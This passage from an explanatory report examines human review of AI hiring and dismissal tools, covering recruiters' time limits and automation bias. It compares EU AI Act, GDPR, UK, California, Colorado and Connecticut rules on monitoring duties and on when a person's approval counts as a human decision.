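The fit is less obvious for a recruiter who approves a tool's rejections and has 20 seconds for each, or 180 an hour. If the tool is wrong in 5% of them, each hour's work contains nine mistakes. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and always finds the mistake. She can check 20 files an hour this way, so if she picks them at random she will catch one mistake on average and approve the other eight. She could instead spend 20 seconds on every file, but the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took about that long without a tool and got 28% of their decisions wrong.

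One of the eight applicants later sues, and the company finds the recruiter's name next to the rejection. If the company says she should have been more careful, it is using her as a moral crumple zone. She approved the rejection, but she could not have checked all 180 files properly, and she had no say in the score or the threshold. The manager who set the pace made it almost certain that most mistakes would get through.

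The reviewer would deserve more of the blame for a wrong decision if she had been able to do something about it, for example if she had three minutes for each file and chose to spend 20 seconds, or if she noticed that the tool rejected everyone with a foreign degree and told nobody. To judge her fairly, an employer needs to know how much time she had, what she could see on her screen, and what happened when she or her colleagues raised concerns.

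A US court would probably order the company to pay the applicant, and the recruiter would owe nothing. The company could still discipline her, but if it kept the same quota, her replacement would also approve about eight mistakes an hour. Making the recruiter responsible for checking the tool would not help unless she could also slow the work down or get the threshold changed.

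## What must an employer keep monitoring by law?

From December 2, 2027, the EU AI Act will require employers to monitor the high-risk AI tools they use to hire and manage people. The Act does not set how often they must do so, and it will exempt many tools already in use. Data protection law already requires employers in the EU and the UK to reassess such tools when the risks change. California and Connecticut mostly require records, risk assessments and disclosure.

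### The employer's duties under Article 26

Under the AI Act, most AI software that ranks, scores or evaluates applicants and workers is classed as high-risk. Employers may still use it, but both they and the vendor have extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the full text of the employer's duties.

The employer must follow the vendor's instructions for use. If the instructions limit a screening tool to graduate jobs and the employer uses it to choose warehouse supervisors, the employer is in breach even if the tool makes no mistakes. An employer can also take on the vendor's much heavier duties by changing what a system is for, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. This could happen if the employer's recruiters rank CVs with a general-purpose chatbot whose maker has clearly excluded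 that use.

The employer must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The recruiter with 20 seconds per file may be competent and trained, but she has no authority over the threshold or the pace of work, so a regulator could well find her employer in breach. But Article 26 sets no minimum time per file, and it lets employers decide how to organise their staff to carry out the oversight measures the vendor has specified.

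Employers must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. A warehouse that feeds its productivity software records from broken scanners would struggle to meet this requirement.

They must also monitor how the tool operates "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information to the vendor, which has its own duty to track the tool's performance after the sale. How closely an employer must monitor the tool therefore depends largely on the vendor's instructions. If the instructions call for a quarterly comparison of selection rates by sex and age, the employer has to make one. If they only recommend "regular monitoring", Article 26 doesn't specify how often to monitor or what to measure. A vendor has some reason to write demanding instructions, since they make it easier to blame the customer later, but they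 also make the product look like more work.

An employer that suspects the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must tell the vendor or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so a biased tool could qualify. But the AI Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. If a tool recommends men at a higher rate than women, the employer has to judge whether the gap is a reason to suspend the tool or whether the men were better qualified. An employer that never calculated the two rates would have no suspicion to act on, but it might be breaching its duty to monitor the tool.

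If the employer controls the tool's automatic logs, it must keep them for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. Logs on the vendor's servers may not be under the employer's control unless the contract gives it access. Six months is too short to detect some kinds of drift. For example, an employer that recruits graduates every September and deletes its logs after six months can't compare one September with the next. It could still compare them by saving monthly totals without names, which raise fewer privacy problems than the full logs.

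Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk tool in the workplace. They must also tell applicants if the tool makes or helps make decisions about them.

Article 26 doesn't require a bias audit. A 2026 amendment, Article 4a, lets employers process sensitive personal data to look for bias in a high-risk tool, but only under strict conditions. For example, other data must be inadequate for finding the bias, and the employer must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendment expressly does not oblige employers to look for bias. Employers don't need this permission to compare men with women or older applicants with younger ones, because EU data protection law does not class sex or age as sensitive. They may need it to compare people by ethnicity or disability.

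### What the vendor has to make possible

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor builds some oversight measures into the software and specifies others for the employer to carry out. Together, these must let the reviewer understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. The reviewer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

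In the pymetrics example of a laggy connection, the vendor could show a warning next to the score and let the recruiter offer the applicant another attempt. Ibrahim Diallo's managers would have needed a button that cancelled his dismissal.

Article 14 also requires measures that enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the tool's recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor. A vendor could add a reminder that the software makes mistakes, and recruiters could read it and still approve the same rejections they would have approved without it. Since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a regulator might ask for better evidence than a reminder. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to measure how many of the tool's mistakes reviewers catch.

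### The delay, and the tools it may spare for good

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, postponed them by 16 months for employment tools. The official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

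Late standards are not in themselves a reason for employers to expect another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the standards. The Commission has since published the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It covers the vendor's quality management system, so it gives employers no guidance on organising reviews.

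The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, but sets no deadline. By September 2, 2027, the Commission must issue guidance on vendors' monitoring plans, including a template. That guidance, due three months before employers' own duties begin, may show them what information their vendors will ask for.

For employers that already use a tool, an exception in Article 111 could matter more than the delay. The new rules will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to Legal 500, the recitals apply this test to each type and model. An employer that bought a screening tool in 2025 might therefore never have Article 26 duties for it. The same would presumably be true of an employer that buys an unchanged version of that model in 2029.

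It is unclear how much a vendor can update an old tool before the tool loses the exception. The AI Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change the vendor did not plan for in its original conformity assessment. A tool from 2025 may never have had such an assessment. If a vendor retrains the model every few months but leaves the rest of the software unchanged, lawyers could argue that the tool has kept the exception or that it has lost it.

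The exception reduces the burden on companies that bought tools before the rules applied, but an old tool needs checking at least as much as a new one. It also gives vendors a reason to avoid redesigning a product, even when a redesign would improve it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if they are never redesigned.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Germany has put its Federal Network Agency in charge, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026) reports that one new Italian decree provides for fines for breaching the oversight and monitoring duties, and another creates a criminal offence linked to omitting human oversight measures. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26. The higher figures that law firms often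 quote, €35 million or 7%, are for prohibited practices such as using AI to read workers' emotions.

### How a tool can fall outside the rules

Article 26 duties don't apply to a tool that isn't AI. Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec (2026), in *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*, classify a tool that learns from past hiring decisions to rank applicants as AI, but not a spreadsheet that filters candidates by years of experience. On that test, a fixed age limit like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used would fall outside the AI Act. Discrimination law would still apply to the limit, but the AI Act would not require anyone to look for it.

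Article 6 also exempts AI systems that would otherwise be high-risk if they do one of four limited jobs:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The vendor decides whether its own tool qualifies. If it does, the employer has no duties under Article 26 for that tool.

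Few tools that judge people should qualify for the exemptions. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets them narrowly and says that a tool does more than a narrow procedural task if it scores or ranks data. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a tool either. A listed system always remains high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate traits such as performance, reliability or behaviour. Software that scores interviews or warehouse productivity does this almost by definition.

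In the European Commission's employment examples, software can qualify for the exemption if it only schedules interviews, checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register or files CVs in a searchable database. Software is high-risk if it ranks applicants, gives them a risk score in a background check or assigns the best shifts to the workers with the best ratings. A program that fills shifts using only opening hours and staff availability would probably not be high-risk, because the AI Act covers task allocation only when it is based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

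Exempt tools can still keep someone from getting a job. For example, filing software might fail to read a two-column CV properly and leave out the applicant's forklift licence. A recruiter who searches the database for that licence won't find the applicant, and Article 26 doesn't require the employer to check for such errors. If the software feeds a ranking tool, however, the draft guidelines treat the two as a single high-risk system.

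The guidelines are not binding, and Legal 500 was still citing them as a draft in November 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exemptions mean. If a vendor claims an exemption, the employer would be wise to ask for the written assessment behind it, and to ask again when the vendor adds a feature that scores people.

### Reviews that employers already owe

Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and how the employer will reduce them. Article 35 specifically covers extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. The UK has kept this rule since leaving the EU.

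The Spanish data protection authority thinks this duty can apply even if a person makes the final decision. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes a warning the authority gave, as a preventive step and not a penalty, to a company that planned to use AI to score and rank CVs. The company argued that people would always make the final decisions and that the tool was regularly audited. The authority still told it to assess the risks, and to complete an impact assessment before using the tool if the processing was likely to be high-risk.

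After adoption, the employer must review the processing against the assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. Raising a tool's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 or starting to use hiring scores for layoffs could be a reason for a review. The employer makes those changes itself, but it may not know that applicants have started writing their cover letters with AI or that the vendor has retrained the model. Article 35 sets no schedule for checking for such changes, so an employer that doesn't monitor the system could miss one that should have led to a review.

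Foodinho planned to update its assessment of facial recognition after three months but took more than three years, so setting a review date does not ensure that the review happens on time. Regulators can also ask for more than the text of the law does. The ICO, for example, expects monthly bias reviews, which is much more specific than Article 35. These rules may change, because EU lawmakers are still negotiating GDPR amendments in another part of the Omnibus package.

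Since February 2025, the AI Act has also required employers to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of the AI they use. The Omnibus softened this duty by clarifying that employers don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Platforms have to look every two years

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise people's work through an app. Article 10 requires a platform to evaluate, together with workers' representatives, how the decisions its automated systems make or support affect the people who work through it. The evaluation must consider working conditions and equal treatment, and must take place at least every two years.

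The platform must also have enough staff for the job, with the authority to override the system, and it may not punish them for using that authority. Article 26 of the AI Act does not protect staff from such punishment. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, including changing or abandoning the system if appropriate.

Two years is a long time between evaluations of a system that makes decisions every day. At the rate Foodinho blocked and deactivated accounts in 2022, a platform that waited the full two years would make about 120,000 such decisions in that time. But the directive at least sets a deadline, so workers' representatives can complain if a platform misses it.

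Most of them can't yet rely on it, because a directive binds private companies only through national law, and most member states missed the deadline of December 2, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed the necessary laws, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays a report by the news site EUobserver, adds Lithuania, bringing the total to four of 27 member states. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, but that is separate from evaluating a platform's software.

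The Commission can take countries that are late in putting a directive into national law to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers, according to Human Rights Watch. Meanwhile, a delivery rider in Berlin has rights under the GDPR but can't demand the two-yearly evaluation. Riders in Italy, where Foodinho operates, should be able to demand it.

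### California's records and risk assessments

California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems took effect on October 1, 2025. They require employers with at least five employees to keep the data from such systems for four years, which is long enough to compare several hiring seasons. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months.

The regulations do not require employers to test their tools for bias. But in a discrimination case, evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant. A court can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, what it found and how the employer responded.

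An employer that tested its tool once in 2025 would therefore have weak evidence in a lawsuit over a rejection in 2028, especially if the vendor had updated the model since. An employer that tests every quarter has better evidence, but only if it acts on the results. If it finds an impact ratio of 0.75 and does nothing, the applicant can use that result against it. Some lawyers may advise clients not to test for this reason, but that is risky in California, where the applicant's lawyer can point to the missing tests. The regulations don't specify how much a good test should count, so the courts will have to decide.

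The state's privacy regulations separately require risk assessments from businesses covered by its consumer privacy law, which include those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. A covered business needs an assessment if it uses software to make hiring, pay or dismissal decisions without human involvement. It also needs one if it uses software to infer applicants' or workers' abilities or performance by systematically observing them, such as by logging keystrokes.

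The business's assessment must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to people's privacy. The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until December 31, 2027 to assess uses that began before that date. They must then report to the California Privacy Protection Agency, and an executive must certify the report under penalty of perjury.

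This makes one named person answerable for the paperwork, which is more than Article 26 does. But an executive could truthfully certify an assessment that describes the tool, its purpose and its safeguards even if no one had checked a sample of rejected applicants. The 45-day limit has the same weakness as the GDPR's review duty, because a business can't respond to a change it hasn't noticed.

### Connecticut's disclosure law

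Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which the governor signed in May 2026, deals mainly with disclosure. Ogletree Deakins explains that employers will have to tell applicants and employees when software makes an employment decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. Only the state attorney general can enforce this duty. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns about AI.

Connecticut's law does not require risk assessments or internal governance, as Holland & Knight (2026) note. *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment* (King and Ray, 2026) similarly reports that the law encourages audits but does not require them. Its ban on using AI as an excuse for discrimination gives employers a reason to check their tools, but they can comply with the disclosure rules without looking at the tools' results.

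The disclosure rules apply to systems that employers deploy on or after October 1, 2027. If the attorney general reads that literally, the rules will not cover a tool that an employer adopts in September 2027. Since October 1, 2026, the same law has required employers that notify the state of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI or other technological change caused them, according to *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (Scace, 2026). That disclosure covers the cause of the layoffs, not whether software chose whom to dismiss.

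### How much monitoring is enough?

The rules specify how long an employer must keep its logs, but not how many of the tool's decisions it must check. An employer that checked either 200 or 3,000 recommendations would be monitoring the tool. Finding no problems in 3,000 is much stronger evidence that problems are rare than finding none in 200, but Article 26 gives no way to tell whether 200 is enough.

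There is a reasonable case for not fixing how often employers must monitor, because a company that hires ten people a year can't produce meaningful statistics every month, while a large retailer could do so every week. But without any minimum, an employer could call an annual meeting with the vendor "monitoring", and a regulator would have to argue about whether it was. The Commission's guidelines on Article 26 could settle some of this. New York City requires one kind of check, a bias audit, every year.

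Until there is more guidance, an employer has to choose its own sample size and schedule and be ready to explain them. The table lists what the rules specify as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must do what | How often | From when | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Employer monitors the tool, assigns competent overseers, reports risks and keeps logs | No interval for monitoring; logs for at least six months | December 2, 2027; older tools only after a significant design change | National market surveillance authorities |
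| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Vendor designs the tool so that people can oversee it | Before sale, for the whole period of use | Same as Article 26 | National market surveillance authorities |
| GDPR and UK GDPR, Article 35 | Employer assesses the risks of the processing and reviews them | Before use, then at least when the risk changes | Already applies | Data protection authorities; the ICO in the UK |
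| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Platform evaluates the effects of automated decisions with workers' representatives | At least every two years | Once national law is in force; the deadline was December 2, 2026 | Data protection and other national authorities |
| California civil rights regulations | Employer keeps data from automated systems; bias testing is optional but counts as evidence | Records for four years; no interval for testing | October 1, 2025 | Civil Rights Department, and applicants and workers through lawsuits |
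| California privacy regulations | Covered business assesses privacy risks | At least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | January 1, 2026; by December 31, 2027 for earlier uses | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general |
| Connecticut Senate Bill 5 | Employer tells applicants and workers about the tool | No monitoring required | Systems deployed from October 1, 2027 | Attorney general |

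## When does a person's approval count as a human decision?

An approval usually counts as a human decision only if the person who gave it looked at the relevant information and could have decided otherwise. Data protection regulators in the EU and the UK use roughly this test, and California's privacy rules contain a similar one. The laws differ more in what happens when an approval fails the test. In the EU the decision may be unlawful, whereas in Colorado the employer can go ahead and the applicant can ask for a proper review afterwards.

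### The EU's rule on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers.

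An employer may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Consent is rarely a safe basis in employment, since someone who needs the job is not free to refuse. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

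The contract exception may cover some hiring. In guidelines from 2018, the European data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one position may need fully automated sifting to produce a shortlist. An employer with 12,000 applications a year could try the same argument, but a regulator might think reading them all was manageable, since it would take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the exception even where a person could have made the decision, as part of GDPR amendments that lawmakers are still negotiating.

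Employers more often rely on the word "solely" in Article 22, which does not apply if a person makes the decision. Under the same guidelines, an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the tool's output. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to rely on a person at the last step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the decisions.

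On December 7, 2023, the court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would be left with a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

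The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning could extend to hiring. Workday's argument in the Mobley case, that it made none of the decisions, is similar to SCHUFA's. The court did not set a threshold, but recruiters who reject 98 of every 100 applicants whom a tool marks "do not recommend" are probably drawing strongly on the score, even if one of them clicks "reject" each time. That would be much harder to conclude if they rejected only 60.

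SCHUFA scored people on its own account and sold the results to many banks, whereas a hiring vendor often scores applicants on the employer's instructions. The employer must then comply with Article 22 and can't say that someone else made the decision. The ruling matters more for a vendor that builds its own profiles of applicants and supplies them to several employers.

Applicants can also use Article 22 to get an explanation, because the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions covered by that article. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

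### Uber and Ola

Two sets of cases about drivers show what a court may want to know about human reviewers. Drivers from the UK and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where its European business is based, after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only detected suspicious patterns and that specialist staff had investigated before anyone lost an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021.

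On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. Staff in Kraków had handled the cases remotely, Uber had not made their qualifications and level of knowledge clear, and the drivers had received no hearing before losing their accounts. The court therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain the reasoning behind them.

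On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in automated decisions about work and fares.

Uber lost largely because it did not give the appeal judges enough evidence that its reviewers had investigated carefully, though they may have done so. An employer that can show only a name and a time next to each dismissal would be in a similar position. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same process, so lawyers can't predict with much confidence which reviews a court will accept.

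### The UK after 2025

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether there was meaningful involvement has to consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling.

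The Act also removed most of the ban. An employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software reject an applicant, but it must still tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data. Sickness records are health data, for example, so an employer would need workers' explicit consent or a legal basis involving substantial public interest before letting software decide, partly from those records, whom to dismiss.

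Under the ICO's guidance on AI, for human involvement to be "meaningful", reviewers have to weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. That is why, in the case study described earlier, the ICO classed the "red" rejections as solely automated even though a trained manager had glanced at them. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

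An employer in London can therefore let software reject applicants in some circumstances where an employer in Paris cannot. Both need to know whether their reviewers are actually making the decisions. If they are not, the UK employer must give people an explanation and a chance to respond.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027, and mainly covers discipline and dismissal. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from using an automated system to break employment, safety or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status (such as race or disability), or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights. Employers also may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system,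 a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The employer must also give the worker a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, and it must give a contact for questions. The worker can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

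SB 947 is weak on what counts as corroboration. The reviewer may use the data behind the tool's output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. In the case of the warehouse worker whose scanner was broken for two shifts, a reviewer who opens the productivity log will see two shifts without a scan, as the software reported, and could call the dismissal corroborated. A call to the worker's supervisor would reveal the mistake, but SB 947 does not require one.

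Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to an April 2026 analysis for the California Legislature, the bill then required a reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever a tool assisted with a decision, and it barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main data. By June, the bill required the investigation only if the employer relied primarily on the tool, according to another analysis for the Legislature. The final law does not mention an independent investigation. Legislators also replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

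These cuts followed Newsom's October 2025 veto of a broader bill, SB 7. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) records that the legislature let the veto stand. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers before using software in many kinds of employment decisions. Newsom shared the concern about misuse, but objected to requiring notices for even harmless tools and to restrictions he considered too broad. SB 947 kept the human check and moved the notice to the point when someone is already losing pay or a job.

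The California bill also leaves many people out. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) notes that the definition of an automated system is broad enough to include software that ranks applicants. But the duties to corroborate and notify protect only employees facing discipline or dismissal. Legislators changed "worker" to "employee" and removed account deactivations from the main duties, so drivers like those who sued Uber would probably not qualify if California law treats them as contractors. A union contract can also waive the bill's requirements if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

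### Who would enforce it?

The labor commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors can enforce SB 947. The bill does not give workers a private right of action, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. An earlier version had allowed workers to sue for damages.

The National Law Review article on the Act describes this as the Act's main flaw. Employees can bring some cases on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, but they cannot claim lost wages or compensation for distress under SB 947. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) gives a slightly more optimistic view for workers, listing reinstatement among the labor commissioner's possible remedies.

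The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper check takes an hour and costs the employer $50. If each unchecked dismissal counts as one violation, then based on the penalty alone, skipping the check is cheaper whenever the chance of enforcement is below 10%. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which could change that calculation.

Once a worker has shown that an employer used a tool, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the tool or that it followed the rules. That would have helped the Uber drivers, who could not see how the company reached its decisions. But the provision first refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from the earlier draft, so an employer's lawyer might argue that the burden of proof doesn't shift in a dismissal case.

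A worker also has to suspect that software was involved. The law does not define "primarily," and an employer that thinks its manager relied mainly on his own judgment will not send a notice. The worker would then have no reason to complain, and nobody would ask the employer to prove anything.

The No Robot Bosses Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would let people sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 for wilful or repeated violations. According to the National Law Review article, the bill has limited support and is unlikely to advance.

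### Two more definitions from January 2027

California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027, to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law. Unlike SB 947, they cover hiring. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains this as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

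Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* sets out three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. If all three are met, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Otherwise, the business must give notice in advance, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer.

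This gives businesses a reason to provide real reviewers, but also a reason to claim they have them, and no regulator has to approve the claim first. The California Privacy Protection Agency also dropped from its risk-assessment rules a passage about evaluating the need for human involvement (*Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, 2025).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) takes effect on the same day, but its coverage depends on whether the tool "materially influenced" the decision. A score or ranking can do that even if a person decides, so adding a reviewer does not take the employer outside the law. The bill replaces the state's 2024 AI act, which would have required employers using high-risk AI to take reasonable care (Byte Back, 2026).

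An employer that uses such a tool to reject an applicant or dismiss a worker has 30 days to explain in plain language what the tool did and what the person's rights are. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for this role and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The law also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence available, to have enough information to understand the output's limits and main factors, and not to default to the output. The vendor must supply instructions for this review where applicable.

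This is the most demanding definition of the five laws, but the employer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a tool leads to 1,000 rejections and 2% of those applicants ask for a review, the 20 reviews take an hour at three minutes each. Reviewing all 1,000 applicants before rejecting them, as a business might do to stay outside California's privacy rules, would take 50 hours. Under Colorado's approach, the other 980 applicants get no review, and some of them will not have known that they had a good case. If 500 people asked, an employer might say that 25 hours of reviews was no longer commercially reasonable.

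Only the Colorado attorney general can enforce these duties, and employers usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The attorney general's office must adopt rules on human review by January 1, 2027. It published a draft in August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for October 26 (Colorado Attorney General's Office, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). The draft emphasises independent review and the power to override the tool (Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

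### Four approvals

The table applies the five sets of rules to four approvals. The first and third concern applicants, and the second and fourth concern dismissals. Several entries are predictions, because no court has applied the American laws or the UK's new articles to facts like these.

| Approval | EU | UK | California privacy rules | Colorado | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter rejects 200 applicants in one click without opening their files | Solely automated; unlawful without an exception | Solely automated; allowed with safeguards | No human involvement, so the rules apply | Allowed; applicants can request a review | Does not cover applicants |
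| A reviewer reads a worker's file but may not overrule the tool | Solely automated | Solely automated | No human involvement | Allowed, but does not count as a review | May be enough if the reviewer agrees with the tool |
| Nobody opens the lower half of a ranked list | Probably solely automated for that half | Probably solely automated for that half | Probably no human involvement for that half | Allowed; applicants can request a review | Does not cover applicants |
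| A manager checks the personnel file and agrees with the tool | Probably a human decision | Probably a human decision | Human involvement, so the rules do not apply | Allowed; the worker can still request a review | Allowed, with notice to the worker |

A bulk approval can be a human decision, for example if a recruiter spends ten hours reading 200 files and then rejects everyone with a single click. But if the employer's records show only 200 rejections at 4:58 pm, the employer will have trouble proving that anyone read the files.

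The rules differ most on reviewers who aren't allowed to overrule the tool. Under the European guidelines, the ICO's guidance and California's privacy rules, such a reviewer's work doesn't count, however thorough it is, because she can't change the result. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will also require overseers to have authority. SB 947 does not mention the reviewer's authority. Her agreement with the tool gives the employer the corroboration it needs. If she concludes that the output is wrong, the employer may not use it, even if her job gives her no power to overrule the tool, though it could still dismiss the worker on other grounds. An employer that discourages reviewers from disagreeing could therefore still comply on paper.

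An employer might argue that by choosing where to stop on the ranked list, the recruiter made a human decision about everyone on it. That is reasonable if she looked at a sample from the lower half and found nobody suitable, but if she stopped because her workday was over, the tool's ranking determined who was rejected. In a layoff, by contrast, the manager typically opens the files of the people selected to go, not those of the people who stay. SB 947 would require corroboration for each person dismissed if "termination", which the bill does not define, includes a layoff.

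The manager who checks the personnel file has the strongest claim to have made a human decision, but his agreement is weaker evidence for the dismissal than it seems. The file may contain two earlier warnings for idleness that the same software issued because of the same broken scanner. The warnings would then match the new recommendation only because all three rest on the same faulty data. Reviewers also tend to follow a tool's recommendations, as the experiments on recruiters found, so he may read an ambiguous file as support for the dismissal.

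In the EU, a manager's check might not be enough to make a dismissal a human decision, because of the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling. If an outside company produced the score and the manager would not have considered dismissal without it, the worker could argue that the manager drew strongly on it. The manager could answer that the file alone gave sufficient reasons. The Court has not decided how much independent reasoning is enough.

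In Colorado, the worker could still ask for a review after the manager's check. The employer might want to send the case back to the same manager, and SB 26-189 does not expressly require a different reviewer. The manager has the authority and knows the file, but he would be judging his own decision, and he is unlikely to learn about the scanner unless he asks someone new.

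## What do bias audits show, and what do they miss?

A bias audit shows whether a tool recommended some groups less often than others among the applicants the auditor counted. It doesn't show whether the recommendations were right, and it can miss large gaps if the auditor combines applications for different jobs. New York City has required yearly audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, but researchers have found few employers that publish one.

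### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page on the law, the employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates 10 business days before using the tool. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the result.

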